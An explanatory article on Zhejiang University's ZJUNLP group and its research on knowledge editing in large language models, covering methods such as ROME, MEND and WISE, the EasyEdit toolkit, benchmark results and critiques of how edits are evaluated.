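# ZJUNLP at Zhejiang University: editing and unlearning knowledge in large language models

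## Who are ZJUNLP, and what does it mean to edit a model's knowledge?

ZJUNLP is a research group at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, that works on knowledge graphs and large language models. Since 2023 it has published surveys, benchmarks, methods and a software toolkit for knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model's output about a chosen fact or topic without changing its other behavior. It also works on unlearning, which means making a model stop producing chosen information, such as private data, without retraining it from scratch.

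A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed afterwards. A model whose training text stops in 2024 will still name Joe Biden as president of the United States, even though Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Retraining the model would fix this but is expensive. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, is cheaper, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *EasyEdit* that on a handful of examples it can overfit and make the model lose abilities it had before. An edit to the model's knowledge is meant to change only that answer.

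### From knowledge graphs to model editing

Huajun Chen and Ningyu Zhang lead the group. Chen is a full professor in the College of Computer Science and Technology. According to the group's website, he also directs the Center for Knowledge Engine, which the university runs with Alibaba and Ant Group, and he was the leading founder of OpenKG, an open community for Chinese knowledge graphs. Zhang is an associate professor in the College of Software.

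A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (United States, president, Joe Biden). Before 2023 the group mostly built these graphs and the tools for filling them. Zhang supervised DeepKE, a toolkit that extracts facts from text, and in 2022 the university and Alibaba released OpenBG, an open graph of business knowledge.

That background partly explains the interest in editing. Correcting a fact in a knowledge graph means overwriting one entry. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) start from the similar idea that a good knowledge base should allow quick, targeted corrections, and many people use language models as knowledge bases. But a neural network has no entry to overwrite. Whatever lets it answer the question about the president is spread over weights that it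 also uses to answer other questions.

The group turned to editing early in 2023, starting its editing toolkit in March and releasing a survey of the field in May. Its focus has since shifted again. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in language technology, lists fourteen papers from 2026 on its page for Ningyu Zhang. Nine concern agents, programs in which a model plans and acts over many steps, and several of those deal with what an agent should keep in memory. Two more are about steering, which changes a model's behavior while it runs without changing its weights. None of the fourteen proposes a new way of editing single facts. One of the agent systems, WorldMind, keeps what it learns about its surroundings in an external store because its designers consider knowledge in weights too rigid to keep up.

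### What counts as a successful edit

The 2023 survey, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, gives the definition that the group has used ever since. An edit is a pair: an input xₑ ("Who is the president of the United States?") and a new answer yₑ ("Donald Trump"). Around each edit lies a scope, the set I of inputs that the edit ought to affect. Everything unrelated belongs to a set O. If f is the model before the edit and fₑ the model after it, then

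fₑ(x) = yₑ for x in I, and fₑ(x) = f(x) for x in O.

So the edited model should give the new answer inside the scope and its old answer, right or wrong, outside it. Three measures follow directly:

- Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited question itself.
- Generalization is the share of reworded versions of that question ("The leader of the United States is") that get the new answer.
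- Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers the edit leaves unchanged. A model that used to say Larry Bird played basketball should still say so.

But the formula doesn't account for other answers that should change because of the edit. When the edit changes the president to Donald Trump, the model should also name Melania Trump as First Lady, an answer the edit didn't supply. The formula allows only the old answer, Jill Biden, or the new answer yₑ, Donald Trump, and both are wrong. Read literally, Zhang and colleagues' later definition even rules out the correct answer, because it requires the edited model to agree with the original on every piece of knowledge except the edited one.

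To address this, Yao and colleagues added a fourth measure, portability, which is how often the model correctly answers questions that depend on the edited fact. These questions use an alias for the subject ("America"), reverse the relation ("Of which country is Donald Trump president?"), or require a further step of reasoning, as the First Lady question does. The researchers credit Jacques Thibodeau with the point that edits need to be tested on their implications. His post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome*, examined the limits of one well-known editing method, mostly on the small model GPT-2. Portability is the most demanding of the four measures and arguably the closest to what people mean by correcting a false belief.

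Zhang and colleagues also divide editing by task. Insertion adds a fact the model lacked, modification replaces one fact with another, and erasure removes a fact. Modification includes both correcting errors and introducing deliberate falsehoods. Researchers often introduce falsehoods in experiments, because a false answer that the model would never have given by itself shows that the edit worked. These categories can overlap. The toolkit's documentation illustrates insertion by changing the number of World Cups that Lionel Messi has won from 0 to 1, but this could also count as modification, since a model that answers "0" already has an answer to replace. Its example of erasure changes a person's phone number to a blank, which is where editing overlaps with unlearning.

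### Four families of methods

The simplest way to change a model's answer is to intercept the question and leave the model itself unchanged. SERAC keeps a list of edits and uses a small classifier to estimate whether any of them covers a new question. If one does, a separate small model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers as before. IKE skips the extra model and writes the new fact into the prompt, along with retrieved examples of three kinds: some copy the new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show an unrelated answer staying the same. Since IKE needs only the prompt, it also works on closed models such as GPT-4. Its weakness is that the added text can sway answers to questions unrelated to the edit.

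A second approach adds parameters to the network and freezes the original ones. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer. When the model's internal state matches a stored entry, GRACE replaces that state with the entry's value, so the model gives the new answer. T-Patcher adds one neuron for each mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that the model grows with every correction.

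MEND changes the model's own weights, using a second network to compute the changes. Fine-tuning on one example produces a gradient, a list of the small weight changes that would make the new answer more likely. Applying that gradient directly tends to damage other answers, so MEND uses an editor network, trained beforehand, to turn it into a safer one. MEND also breaks each gradient into small factors to keep the editor a manageable size.

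Locate-then-edit methods find the weights tied to a fact and then compute the change directly, without a trained editor. ROME edits one fact at a time, while MEMIT edits many at once and spreads the change over several layers.

Wang and colleagues timed ten edits with each method on LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023:

| Method | What changes | Training needed first | Several edits at once | Time for ten edits | GPU memory |
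|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | external model | yes | yes | 8 s | 42 GB |
| IKE | the prompt | store of examples | no | 5 s | 52 GB |
| GRACE | added codebook | no | no | 143 s | 28 GB |
| MEND | feed-forward weights | yes | yes | 6 s | 46 GB |
| ROME | feed-forward weights | no | no | 188 s | 31 GB |
| MEMIT | feed-forward weights | no | yes | 169 s | 33 GB |

MEND is about thirty times as fast as ROME here, but only after someone has trained its editor for that model. For a single correction, ROME may well take less time overall.

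### How ROME rewrites a fact

Much of the later work extends ROME or reacts to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by asking where in a model a fact comes from. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They ran each sentence three times. On a clean run, they recorded every internal activation. On a corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually ruins the answer. On the last run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its clean value and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

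Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward layers, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. Their contribution at this position peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the part that moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any one of those middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which is why ROME edits only one.

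A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the pattern of activity that represents the subject, and the value Wk encodes what the model recalls about it. If the columns of a matrix K are all the existing keys and the columns of V are their values, then WK is close to V after training. ROME computes a new matrix W' that keeps W'K as close to V as possible while satisfying W'k = v exactly, where k is the key of the edited subject and v is the new value.

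This is least squares with a constraint, and it has an exact solution. Write C for KKᵀ. The original W satisfies WC = VKᵀ, since it already minimizes the error. With the constraint and a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, the condition becomes W'C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the memory should return and the one it returns now. Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

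In the presidency example, k is the activity at the last token of "United States", averaged over 50 short random openings so that it does not depend on one context. An optimizer then searches for v, the vector that makes "Donald Trump" the most likely completion of the prompt when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that alter how the model continues "United States is a", so that the model still treats the United States as a country. The weights change only once, after the search, by the formula above.

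A two-dimensional example shows how the formula affects other keys. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, k = (1,0) and v = (0,1). Then Wk = (1,0), so the gap is (−1,1), the denominator is 1, and Λ = (−1,1). The new matrix W' has rows (0,0) and (1,1). It sends (1,0) to (0,1), as required, and still sends (0,1) to (0,1), because that key is at right angles to the edited one. But it sends (1,1) to (0,2) instead of (1,1), because that key overlaps with k. At full size, the output for any other key x likewise shifts by Λ times the overlap kᵀC⁻¹x, so the model can lose some of what it recalled about subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

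The matrix C determines which keys this damage affects. Suppose the two components of a key tend to occur together in ordinary text, so that C's off-diagonal entries are 0.5. The same edit now sends (1,1) to (0.5, 1.5), half the previous disturbance, but it also moves (0,1), which it previously left unchanged, to (0.5, 0.5). ROME reduces the damage to directions that are common in text but increases it in rare ones.

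The key k is another source of trouble because it comes from the end of the subject's name, before the model has processed what the question is about. "United States" therefore has much the same key whether the question concerns its president, capital or currency, and only the choice of v distinguishes those facts. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the locating step tends to pick out the area tied to the entity, not the whole fact.

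The formula also requires the matrix C to have an inverse. Yao and colleagues found that C had no inverse in Meta's OPT-13B, and both ROME and MEMIT failed on that model. A later method, AlphaEdit, addresses the overlap problem by projecting the weight change so that it has no effect on a set of keys the editor chooses to preserve.

### EasyEdit

By 2023 each of these methods had its own code, data format and scoring, which made them laborious to compare. EasyEdit, the group's Python library, puts them behind one interface. Its Editor module prepares each edit request for the chosen model. Its Method module contains the editing techniques, which all provide the same function, so switching from ROME to MEND means changing only a line or two. Its Evaluate module computes the measures. A configuration file holds settings such as the model and the layer to edit, and a Trainer module trains methods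 like MEND and SERAC that need it before they can make edits.

A user supplies a prompt and a new answer. To measure more than reliability, the user adds reworded prompts, unrelated prompts, and prompts that depend on the edit, with correct answers for the last two. Some of the unrelated prompts in EasyEdit's usage guide, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, are deliberately awkward, with a false statement about one athlete's sport directly before a question about another's. The library returns the edited model and scores from before and after the edit. By default, it restores the original weights after every edit, so each score is for a model with only one edit. A separate setting, sequential editing, lets edits accumulate on one model. As of mid-2024, users could undo an edit in such a series only with GRACE.

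EasyEdit's README on GitHub records the project's history. The group launched the project on 25 March 2023, released version 0.0.1 on 12 July and published the paper in August. By the end of the year the library could also edit models that take images. The benchmark KnowEdit followed in January 2024. WISE, a method for long series of edits, and a method for making models refuse harmful requests were added later that year. The list of supported techniques grew from eleven in March 2024 to nineteen. Together they cover eight families of models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and the older GPT models. Support varies by technique, from all eight families for MEND to one for MELO, a relative of GRACE.

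EasyEdit2 added steering in April 2025. The largest recent upgrade, on 8 July 2026, added support for new models and for version 5 of Transformers, the standard library for running open models. It also made editing across several GPUs more reliable.

The README lists model sizes from 1 to 65 billion weights. Nearly all of these models are open, and most of the methods, including ROME, MEMIT and MEND, cannot run without access to the weights. In August 2023 the group added support for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, which returns the name of a customized model instead of its weights.

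### Teaching and outside use

The group has also taught knowledge editing, with a three-hour tutorial at the AACL conference in 2023, a half-day one at LREC-COLING in May 2024 and another at IJCAI later that year. A session planned for AAAI 2024 did not take place because the speakers could not attend in person, according to EasyEdit's notice of 20 February 2024, and the group released the slides instead. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and Deng, 2024), the outline for the LREC-COLING tutorial, divides the time evenly between methods that preserve the model's weights and methods that change them. It includes a warning that the same techniques can make a model produce harmful content.

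The group also keeps a public list of papers on editing. In August 2025, ZJUNLP's GitHub page showed 1,134 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) for the list and about 2,500 for the EasyEdit toolkit, up from the 1,610 that the software index Ecosyste.ms counted for EasyEdit in July 2024. The group may have stopped updating the list. In June 2026, OpenTrain's page on *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* still gave 12 July 2025 as the date of the list's last change.

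Work that others have built on the toolkit is better evidence of use than stars, which measure attention. Researchers studying models that write code built a benchmark, CLMEEval, on EasyEdit, and the software engineering conference ICSE accepted their paper for 2025. Outside programmers have contributed editing methods and a stricter way of scoring, and have helped find errors in the group's published results. The vocabulary has spread too. *Editing the Moving World* (2026), a benchmark for editing models that process video, lists reliability, locality and generality as the traditional measures.

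A shared library's defaults and mistakes can also carry over into the studies that use it. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, ran ROME at EasyEdit's default layer without doing its own causal tracing. The study also planned to test MEND but dropped it after unexpectedly poor results, which it attributed to a likely implementation error in the library.

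## How well do single edits work?

On the field's early tests, the best methods rarely failed at a single edit. Yao and colleagues compared ten methods in 2023, making one edit at a time and restoring the model before the next. Earlier studies had mostly used models with under a billion weights. They used T5-XL, which has three billion weights and separate networks for reading input and writing output, and GPT-J, which has six billion and one network for both.

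The edits came from two datasets. ZsRE contains short factual questions, such as "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?". CounterFact contains false statements to insert. Its locality tests use facts of the same kind as the edited one, whereas those for ZsRE use questions from an unrelated collection.

The table gives scores in percent for six of the methods on GPT-J and ZsRE. The last three columns are the parts of portability.

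| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Alias | Reversal | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 90 | 90 | 100 | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| T-Patcher | 97 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 34 | 3 |
| MEND | 98 | 98 | 97 | 42 | 0 | 11 |
| ROME | 99 | 95 | 99 | 37 | 46 | 51 |
| MEMIT | 99 | 87 | 100 | 28 | 48 | 53 |
| IKE | 100 | 100 | 59 | 89 | 93 | 55 |

For the one-step questions, GPT-4 linked the new answer to a further fact, and the researchers kept only facts that the unedited model already knew. If an edit moves Humphrey from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student, not Dublin. ROME got about half of these questions right. Ignorance of the further fact can't explain the failures, because the model knew it before the edit. ROME scored 37% when a question used an alias for the subject, which fits the way it works,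 since a different name can produce a different key.

High locality means little if a method makes few of its edits. KE, an older relative of MEND, left 94% of unrelated answers on ZsRE unchanged but made only 7% of its edits. Fine-tuning a single layer had the opposite problem on CounterFact, where it made 99.9% of the edits but preserved only 1% of the unrelated answers. Even ROME was less precise than its 94% locality on CounterFact's ordinary questions suggests. Its locality fell to 50% when the researchers put the edited statement in front of an unrelated question.

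Some methods also failed on some models. ROME and MEMIT couldn't edit T5-XL, and on OPT-13B ROME's reliability on ZsRE was 22% and MEMIT's was 8%. Yao and colleagues blame the matrix C in ROME's formula, which has no inverse in OPT-13B. Model size wasn't the cause, since ROME reached 99% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B.

A matrix like C has no inverse if some combination of the keys' components is zero for every key in the sample. The simplest case would be a neuron that never fires on the sampled text, because its row and column in C would contain only zeros. ROME in effect divides by how common each direction is among the keys, so here it would have to divide by zero. The researchers tried approximating the solution by least squares instead, but the results were poor. They think MEMIT did worse because it needs the calculation in several layers.

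### KnowEdit and the return of fine-tuning

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues combined six existing datasets into a benchmark, KnowEdit, and used it to test eight editing methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. Three datasets cover ordinary facts: ZsRE, facts added to the database Wikidata after July 2022, and false statements about popular subjects. A fourth, WikiBio, takes biographies written by GPT-3 and replaces invented sentences with real ones from Wikipedia. The other two concern a chatbot's sentiment about a topic and the erasure of private information. KnowEdit combines reliability and generalization into one score, called edit success.

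The early scores were partly wrong. In November 2024 the group fixed bugs in EasyEdit that had lowered the results for ROME and MEMIT, improved its version of AdaLoRA, which trains small added matrices, and replaced the main table. Some older figures remain in the paper's text. These are the corrected scores, in percent, for 1,266 recent facts:

| Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
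| FT-M | 100 | 65 | 64 |
| AdaLoRA | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| SERAC | 99 | 64 | 100 |
| ROME | 97 | 55 | 55 |
| MEMIT | 97 | 56 | 52 |
| MEND | 96 | 56 | 95 |
| ICE | 61 | 37 | 33 |
| FT-L | 56 | 41 | 44 |

FT-M and FT-L both fine-tune the same single layer and differ only in what they train the model to predict. FT-L, the version from the ROME paper, uses the prediction at the last token of the question to raise the probability of every token of the answer. FT-M trains the model to produce the answer one token after another, as ordinary fine-tuning does. That change raised edit success from 56% to 100%. In August 2023 Wang and colleagues had reported that editing beats traditional fine-tuning, but much of that advantage seems to have come from comparing it with a weak version of fine-tuning. EasyEdit's README thanks a GitHub user for the suggestion that led to the fix.

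Zhang and colleagues call FT-M the best method overall. For facts alone, whether it is best depends on how important it is to keep unrelated answers unchanged. FT-M changed more than a third of those answers here, while SERAC changed none and nearly matched FT-M on the other two scores. On the false statements about popular subjects, SERAC was slightly ahead on portability (76% to 74%) and far ahead on locality (99% to 77%). However, SERAC needs training beforehand, its small extra model writes more repetitive text, and its locality on ZsRE was only 30%.

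ROME's locality is much lower here than the 99% in the 2023 survey, probably largely because the test questions differ. The group has published two sets of ZsRE results for Llama-2-7B, and ROME's locality is 99.6% in one and 54% in the other. For KnowEdit, the researchers replaced the original unrelated questions with new ones, some of which ask about other facts of the edited subject. ROME probably struggles with those because it uses much the same key for every fact about a subject.

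The group also checked for wider damage by making five edits in a row and then running general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores barely changed, except that FT-L lost 11 points on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, could hardly have revealed damage, because the unedited model scored 7% on it and guessing gives about 25%.

### When the model has to write the answer itself

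The main outside criticism is about how researchers score edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) objected above all to teacher forcing. In normal use, a model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, the test feeds the model the question together with the correct answer and checks at each position whether the model would have predicted the next correct token. All the predictions come from a single pass, and none depends on the tokens predicted before it (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026).

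Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The right answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Their edited model, writing freely, answers "Beyoncé is the writer". Under teacher forcing its first prediction is also "Beyoncé", but the test then supplies "BC", and the model correctly continues with "Jean". Its full set of predictions is "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad". Three of the five words match the right answer, so the model scores 60% even though the answer it writes freely is wrong.

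To measure how much this matters, the researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets, and edited only answers that the model had got wrong. They ran six methods through EasyEdit and scored them on the usual test and on a stricter one, in which an instruction came before the question, the model wrote its own answer and decided where to stop, and GPT-4o-mini judged the result. On Llama-2-7B-chat, average reliability was 96.8% on the usual test and 38.5% on the stricter one.

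Both figures come from the same questions, so harder questions don't explain the drop. On the older datasets, average reliability across three models also fell, from 96% to 44% on ZsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact.

A smaller experiment on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions separates the causes. The table shows reliability in percent, and each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

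| Method | Usual test | Instruction added | Model writes the answer | GPT-4o-mini judges it | Model decides where to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

For every method but GRACE, the largest loss comes at the last step. Yang and colleagues count this loss under teacher forcing too, because feeding in the correct answer also reveals its length. But failing to stop is different from not knowing the answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Such replies would often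 be good enough for a program that reads only the first few words, but they might not be for a person who reads the whole reply. The researchers suggest looking for better ways to make edited models stop.

GRACE loses most of its score when an instruction precedes the question, presumably because the extra text shifts the model's internal state away from the stored entry. WISE, which ZJUNLP helped to develop, also does badly. Yang and colleagues left out methods that put facts in the prompt, and they tested no model with more than eight billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

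### The group's response

ZJUNLP accepted the criticism and, on 4 March 2025, within weeks of the paper's first appearance, added the stricter test to EasyEdit as an option beside the old one. In the README, the group wrote that the new test better matches real-world requirements and thanked Wanli Yang, the paper's first author, for contributing it. In May the group added a link to *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, a post by Yao, who had also led the 2023 survey, Chen and colleagues. They argued that success on ZsRE and CounterFact isn't enough to show that a model has absorbed a fact. AlphaEdit, for instance, scores 91% on reworded questions after a series of edits, yet they found the text that edited models write in practice still unsatisfactory.

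It's less clear whether the criticism applies to KnowEdit's scores. Zhang and colleagues write that the model generated each answer freely, but they ran the experiments in EasyEdit, and the README describes the library's original test as teacher forcing. FT-M's edit success was 100% in KnowEdit, but 61% when the same model had to write its answers to QAEdit's questions. That gap would fit the README's description, though the questions differ. As of March 2026, the README still showed the KnowEdit scores from November 2024.

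*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses free writing as a core measure, citing Yang and colleagues, and describes teacher forcing as common in earlier work.

### Is it better to put the fact in the prompt?

In the 2023 survey, IKE, which writes the new fact and some examples into the prompt, had the best scores on reversed questions and on questions one step away from that fact. EasyEdit's later results for Llama-2-7B on ZsRE are similar, with 68% portability for IKE, 57% for ROME and 61% for MEMIT. But IKE's locality was 69%, while the other two scored above 99%.

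ICE also uses the prompt, and it did poorly on KnowEdit. That result may not apply to other prompt-based methods, because ICE simply puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's existing knowledge conflicts with the added sentence. A practical system would also add a fact only when the question calls for it.

He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested a system of that kind, called Selective Contextual Reasoning. It stores new facts as text and searches them when a question arrives. If it finds a relevant fact, it adds it to the prompt. Otherwise the model gets the question alone. The researchers compared the system with twelve editing methods on four models of seven or eight billion weights, one of them trained for step-by-step reasoning. The models had to write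 their own answers. By the researchers' count, only ICE's developers had required this before. The data included two of KnowEdit's fact datasets and a set of news-like events that each involve several related statements.

In every setting, the retrieval system beat the methods that change or add weights. Models edited with those methods mostly lost the ability to combine an edited fact with others. He and colleagues were testing their own system, which calls for some caution, but the result agrees with IKE's lead in ZJUNLP's own data. Retrieval looks like the better default for keeping a chatbot's facts current. It doesn't replace editing everywhere, because someone who downloads an open model gets its weights without the store of corrections. Zhang and colleagues give the permanence of weight changes as a reason to make them.

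More recent studies test whether edits that produce correct answers also change what the model knows. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds questions that negate the edited fact or ask the model to check it. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden should also reject the statement that Biden is president. Current methods proved fragile on such questions. The paper argues that the goal of editing itself encourages shortcuts, because a method can succeed by linking a prompt to an answer without changing how the model interprets the statement. *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn* (2026) reports a similar pattern, which it calls "surface compliance", in which edited models reproduce the target answer but keep their earlier beliefs.

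*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures how uncertain a model's answers become when prompts are reworded. Across several models and datasets, a single edit consistently raised this uncertainty when the method changed the model's weights. An edit can therefore pass the usual test and still leave the model less certain of the fact than before.

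### Images, concepts, opinions and Chinese

ZJUNLP has also applied editing to things other than short facts in text. These edits are harder to score because a correct response is often not a single name or date.

*Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, which the group released in October 2023, covers models that take images as well as text. Its two datasets are for answering questions about images (E-VQA) and captioning them (E-IC). An edit could, for example, correct what the model says is in a photograph. Locality has two parts here, because the edit should not change the model's answers to ordinary text questions or to questions about other images. EasyEdit now supports editing four image models: the older BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and the newer LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. Its July 2026 upgrade improved this support. Other researchers extended the idea to video in 2026.

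Editing a concept means changing the definition of a whole category. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) includes ConceptEdit, a dataset prepared for GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama-2-chat and Mistral. One of its measures compares the edited model's definition with the intended one. Another tracks how the edit affects the category's members. If an edit redefined "fruit", for example, it might also change whether the model counts a tomato as one. This resembles portability, except that a single edit can affect very many answers.

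*Editing Personality for Large Language Models* treats opinions as signs of personality. An edit changes the model's opinion on one topic so that it expresses a chosen trait from the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. A trained classifier checks which trait the model's text expresses, and GPT-4 also rates the text. KnowEdit's sentiment dataset, which tests whether an edit can make a chatbot positive or negative about one subject, such as bananas, gives some idea of how hard such edits are. SERAC succeeded in 63% of cases and no other method in more than 53%. FT-M, which had been nearly perfect on facts, succeeded in 46%.

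CKnowEdit covers Chinese language and culture, including classical poetry, proverbs, idioms, pronunciation and geography. It also draws on Ruozhiba, an online forum known for trick questions. Each entry pairs a wrong answer that a model gave with the right one, so the edits correct real mistakes, whereas CounterFact's edits insert false facts. In January 2025, a month before Yang and colleagues' paper came out, the group switched CKnowEdit's scoring to a judge model and updated its results, saying that this was closer to real use.

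## Do corrections last, and does the model reason with them?

Most of the scores so far come from models with a single edit. Keeping a model up to date would take many edits, each made on top of the earlier ones. In the group's early tests, methods that change the model's weights handled this badly. In the 2023 survey, ROME held up for 10 edits but had deteriorated by 100, and MEND was already much worse after 10. MEMIT declined more gently. SERAC and T-Patcher, which freeze the original weights, stayed fairly stable. When the group later mixed facts from three of KnowEdit's datasets, FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA all scored far lower after 1,000 edits, though AdaLoRA was fairly steady up to about 100.

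The group suggests two reasons. These methods write every fact into the same few layers. They also rely on calculations made for the original model, which fit less well as edits change it. For example, MEND's editor network was trained on an unedited model.

### Damage to the rest of the model

KnowEdit's finding that editing hardly affects general abilities was based on five edits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made many more in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, inserting CounterFact's false statements one after another and running general tests along the way. The table shows Llama-2-7B's MMLU scores in percent. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

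| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 10 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 20 | 44 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 50 | 27 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 100 | 0 | 44 | 46 | 46 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | – | 0 | 46 | 46 |

A model that scores zero does worse than guessing because it no longer produces usable answers. After enough edits, it responds to any input with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect. With fewer edits, its answers are readable but worse. In one arithmetic problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer in its third than in its second. The unedited model correctly gives the total as 366, but after 50 edits with ROME it answers 9. Those 50 edits cut its score on the whole set of such problems from 14% to 4%.

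PMET brought Mistral-7B's scores on all four general tests to zero within 20 edits, although it looks safe in the table, which covers a different model. In a family of models from 160 million to 12 billion weights, the larger ones deteriorated more slowly under ROME, but size made little difference under MEMIT. The researchers conclude that most current methods suit no more than a few dozen updates. They didn't focus on whether the edits held, so a method could also do well on these tests by changing very little.

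### When edits bear on each other

Edits can also interfere with each other because of what they mean. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a ZJUNLP study (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), calls one such problem knowledge conflict. In its example, a first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Jacques is then no longer Marie's husband, but the model may still complete "Jacques is the husband of" with "Marie".

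Two edits can also conflict through a third fact. For example, one edit might change the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the next might change the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Since *Hamlet* is one of Shakespeare's notable works, the researchers expect the model to say that *Hamlet* is in German.

They tested such pairs on GPT2-XL and GPT-J by measuring how much the second edit lowered the probability of the outdated fact. The table gives the percentage reductions for GPT-J. The first column is a control in which both edits change the answer to the same question. The last column shows how much the probability fell for the fact that links the two edits, such as the one about Shakespeare and *Hamlet*, which neither edit was meant to change.

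| Method | Same question | Reversed relation | Linked by a third fact | Loss of the linking fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 97 | 89 | 90 |
| MEND | 82 | 61 | 64 | 43 |
| ROME | 94 | 0 | 39 | 81 |
| MEMIT | 89 | −1 | 29 | 65 |

ROME can overwrite its own edit when the question stays the same, but a reversed edit leaves the old fact untouched. This is because ROME attaches the second edit to the key for Jacques, while the old fact, that Marie's husband is Jacques, depends on the key for Marie. Fine-tuning removes the outdated fact in every case, but it also removes most of the linking fact.

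The other problem the study covers is knowledge distortion, the damage that remains after one edit changes a fact and another changes it back. The second edit would restore a knowledge graph exactly, but it often doesn't restore a model. The researchers show this with questions that have several right answers. For example, Joe Biden was born in Scranton or, less specifically, in America. After edits changed his birthplace and then restored it, the model was much less likely to give either answer.

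On GPT-J, 57% of the other right answers were less probable after such a round trip with MEMIT than before it, compared with 67% for ROME and 96% for fine-tuning. This measure counts any decrease, however slight, so it doesn't show how large the decreases were.

Their remedy, Multi-Label Edit, writes three right answers into the model together. Combined with MEMIT, it cut the 57% to 2%. On a harder set, where the edited answer had little to do with the other right answers, it cut the figure from 72% to 4%, but the success rate of the edits fell from nearly 100% to 80%. The method also requires the other right answers in advance, which the researchers took from a knowledge graph. Reloading a saved copy of the original weights reverses an edit completely, but also discards every edit made since.

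### WISE: a second memory for edits

ZJUNLP's own attempt at long series of edits came in 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, describe an "impossible triangle": over many edits, no existing method combined reliability, generalization and locality. These are some of their scores, in percent, after 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B with ZsRE's questions:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
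|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a penalty against forgetting | 76 | 69 | 8 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT, edits in batches | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |

Methods that change the model's original weights damage its answers to unrelated questions. GRACE avoids this by storing each edit separately, but its edits rarely apply when a question is reworded.

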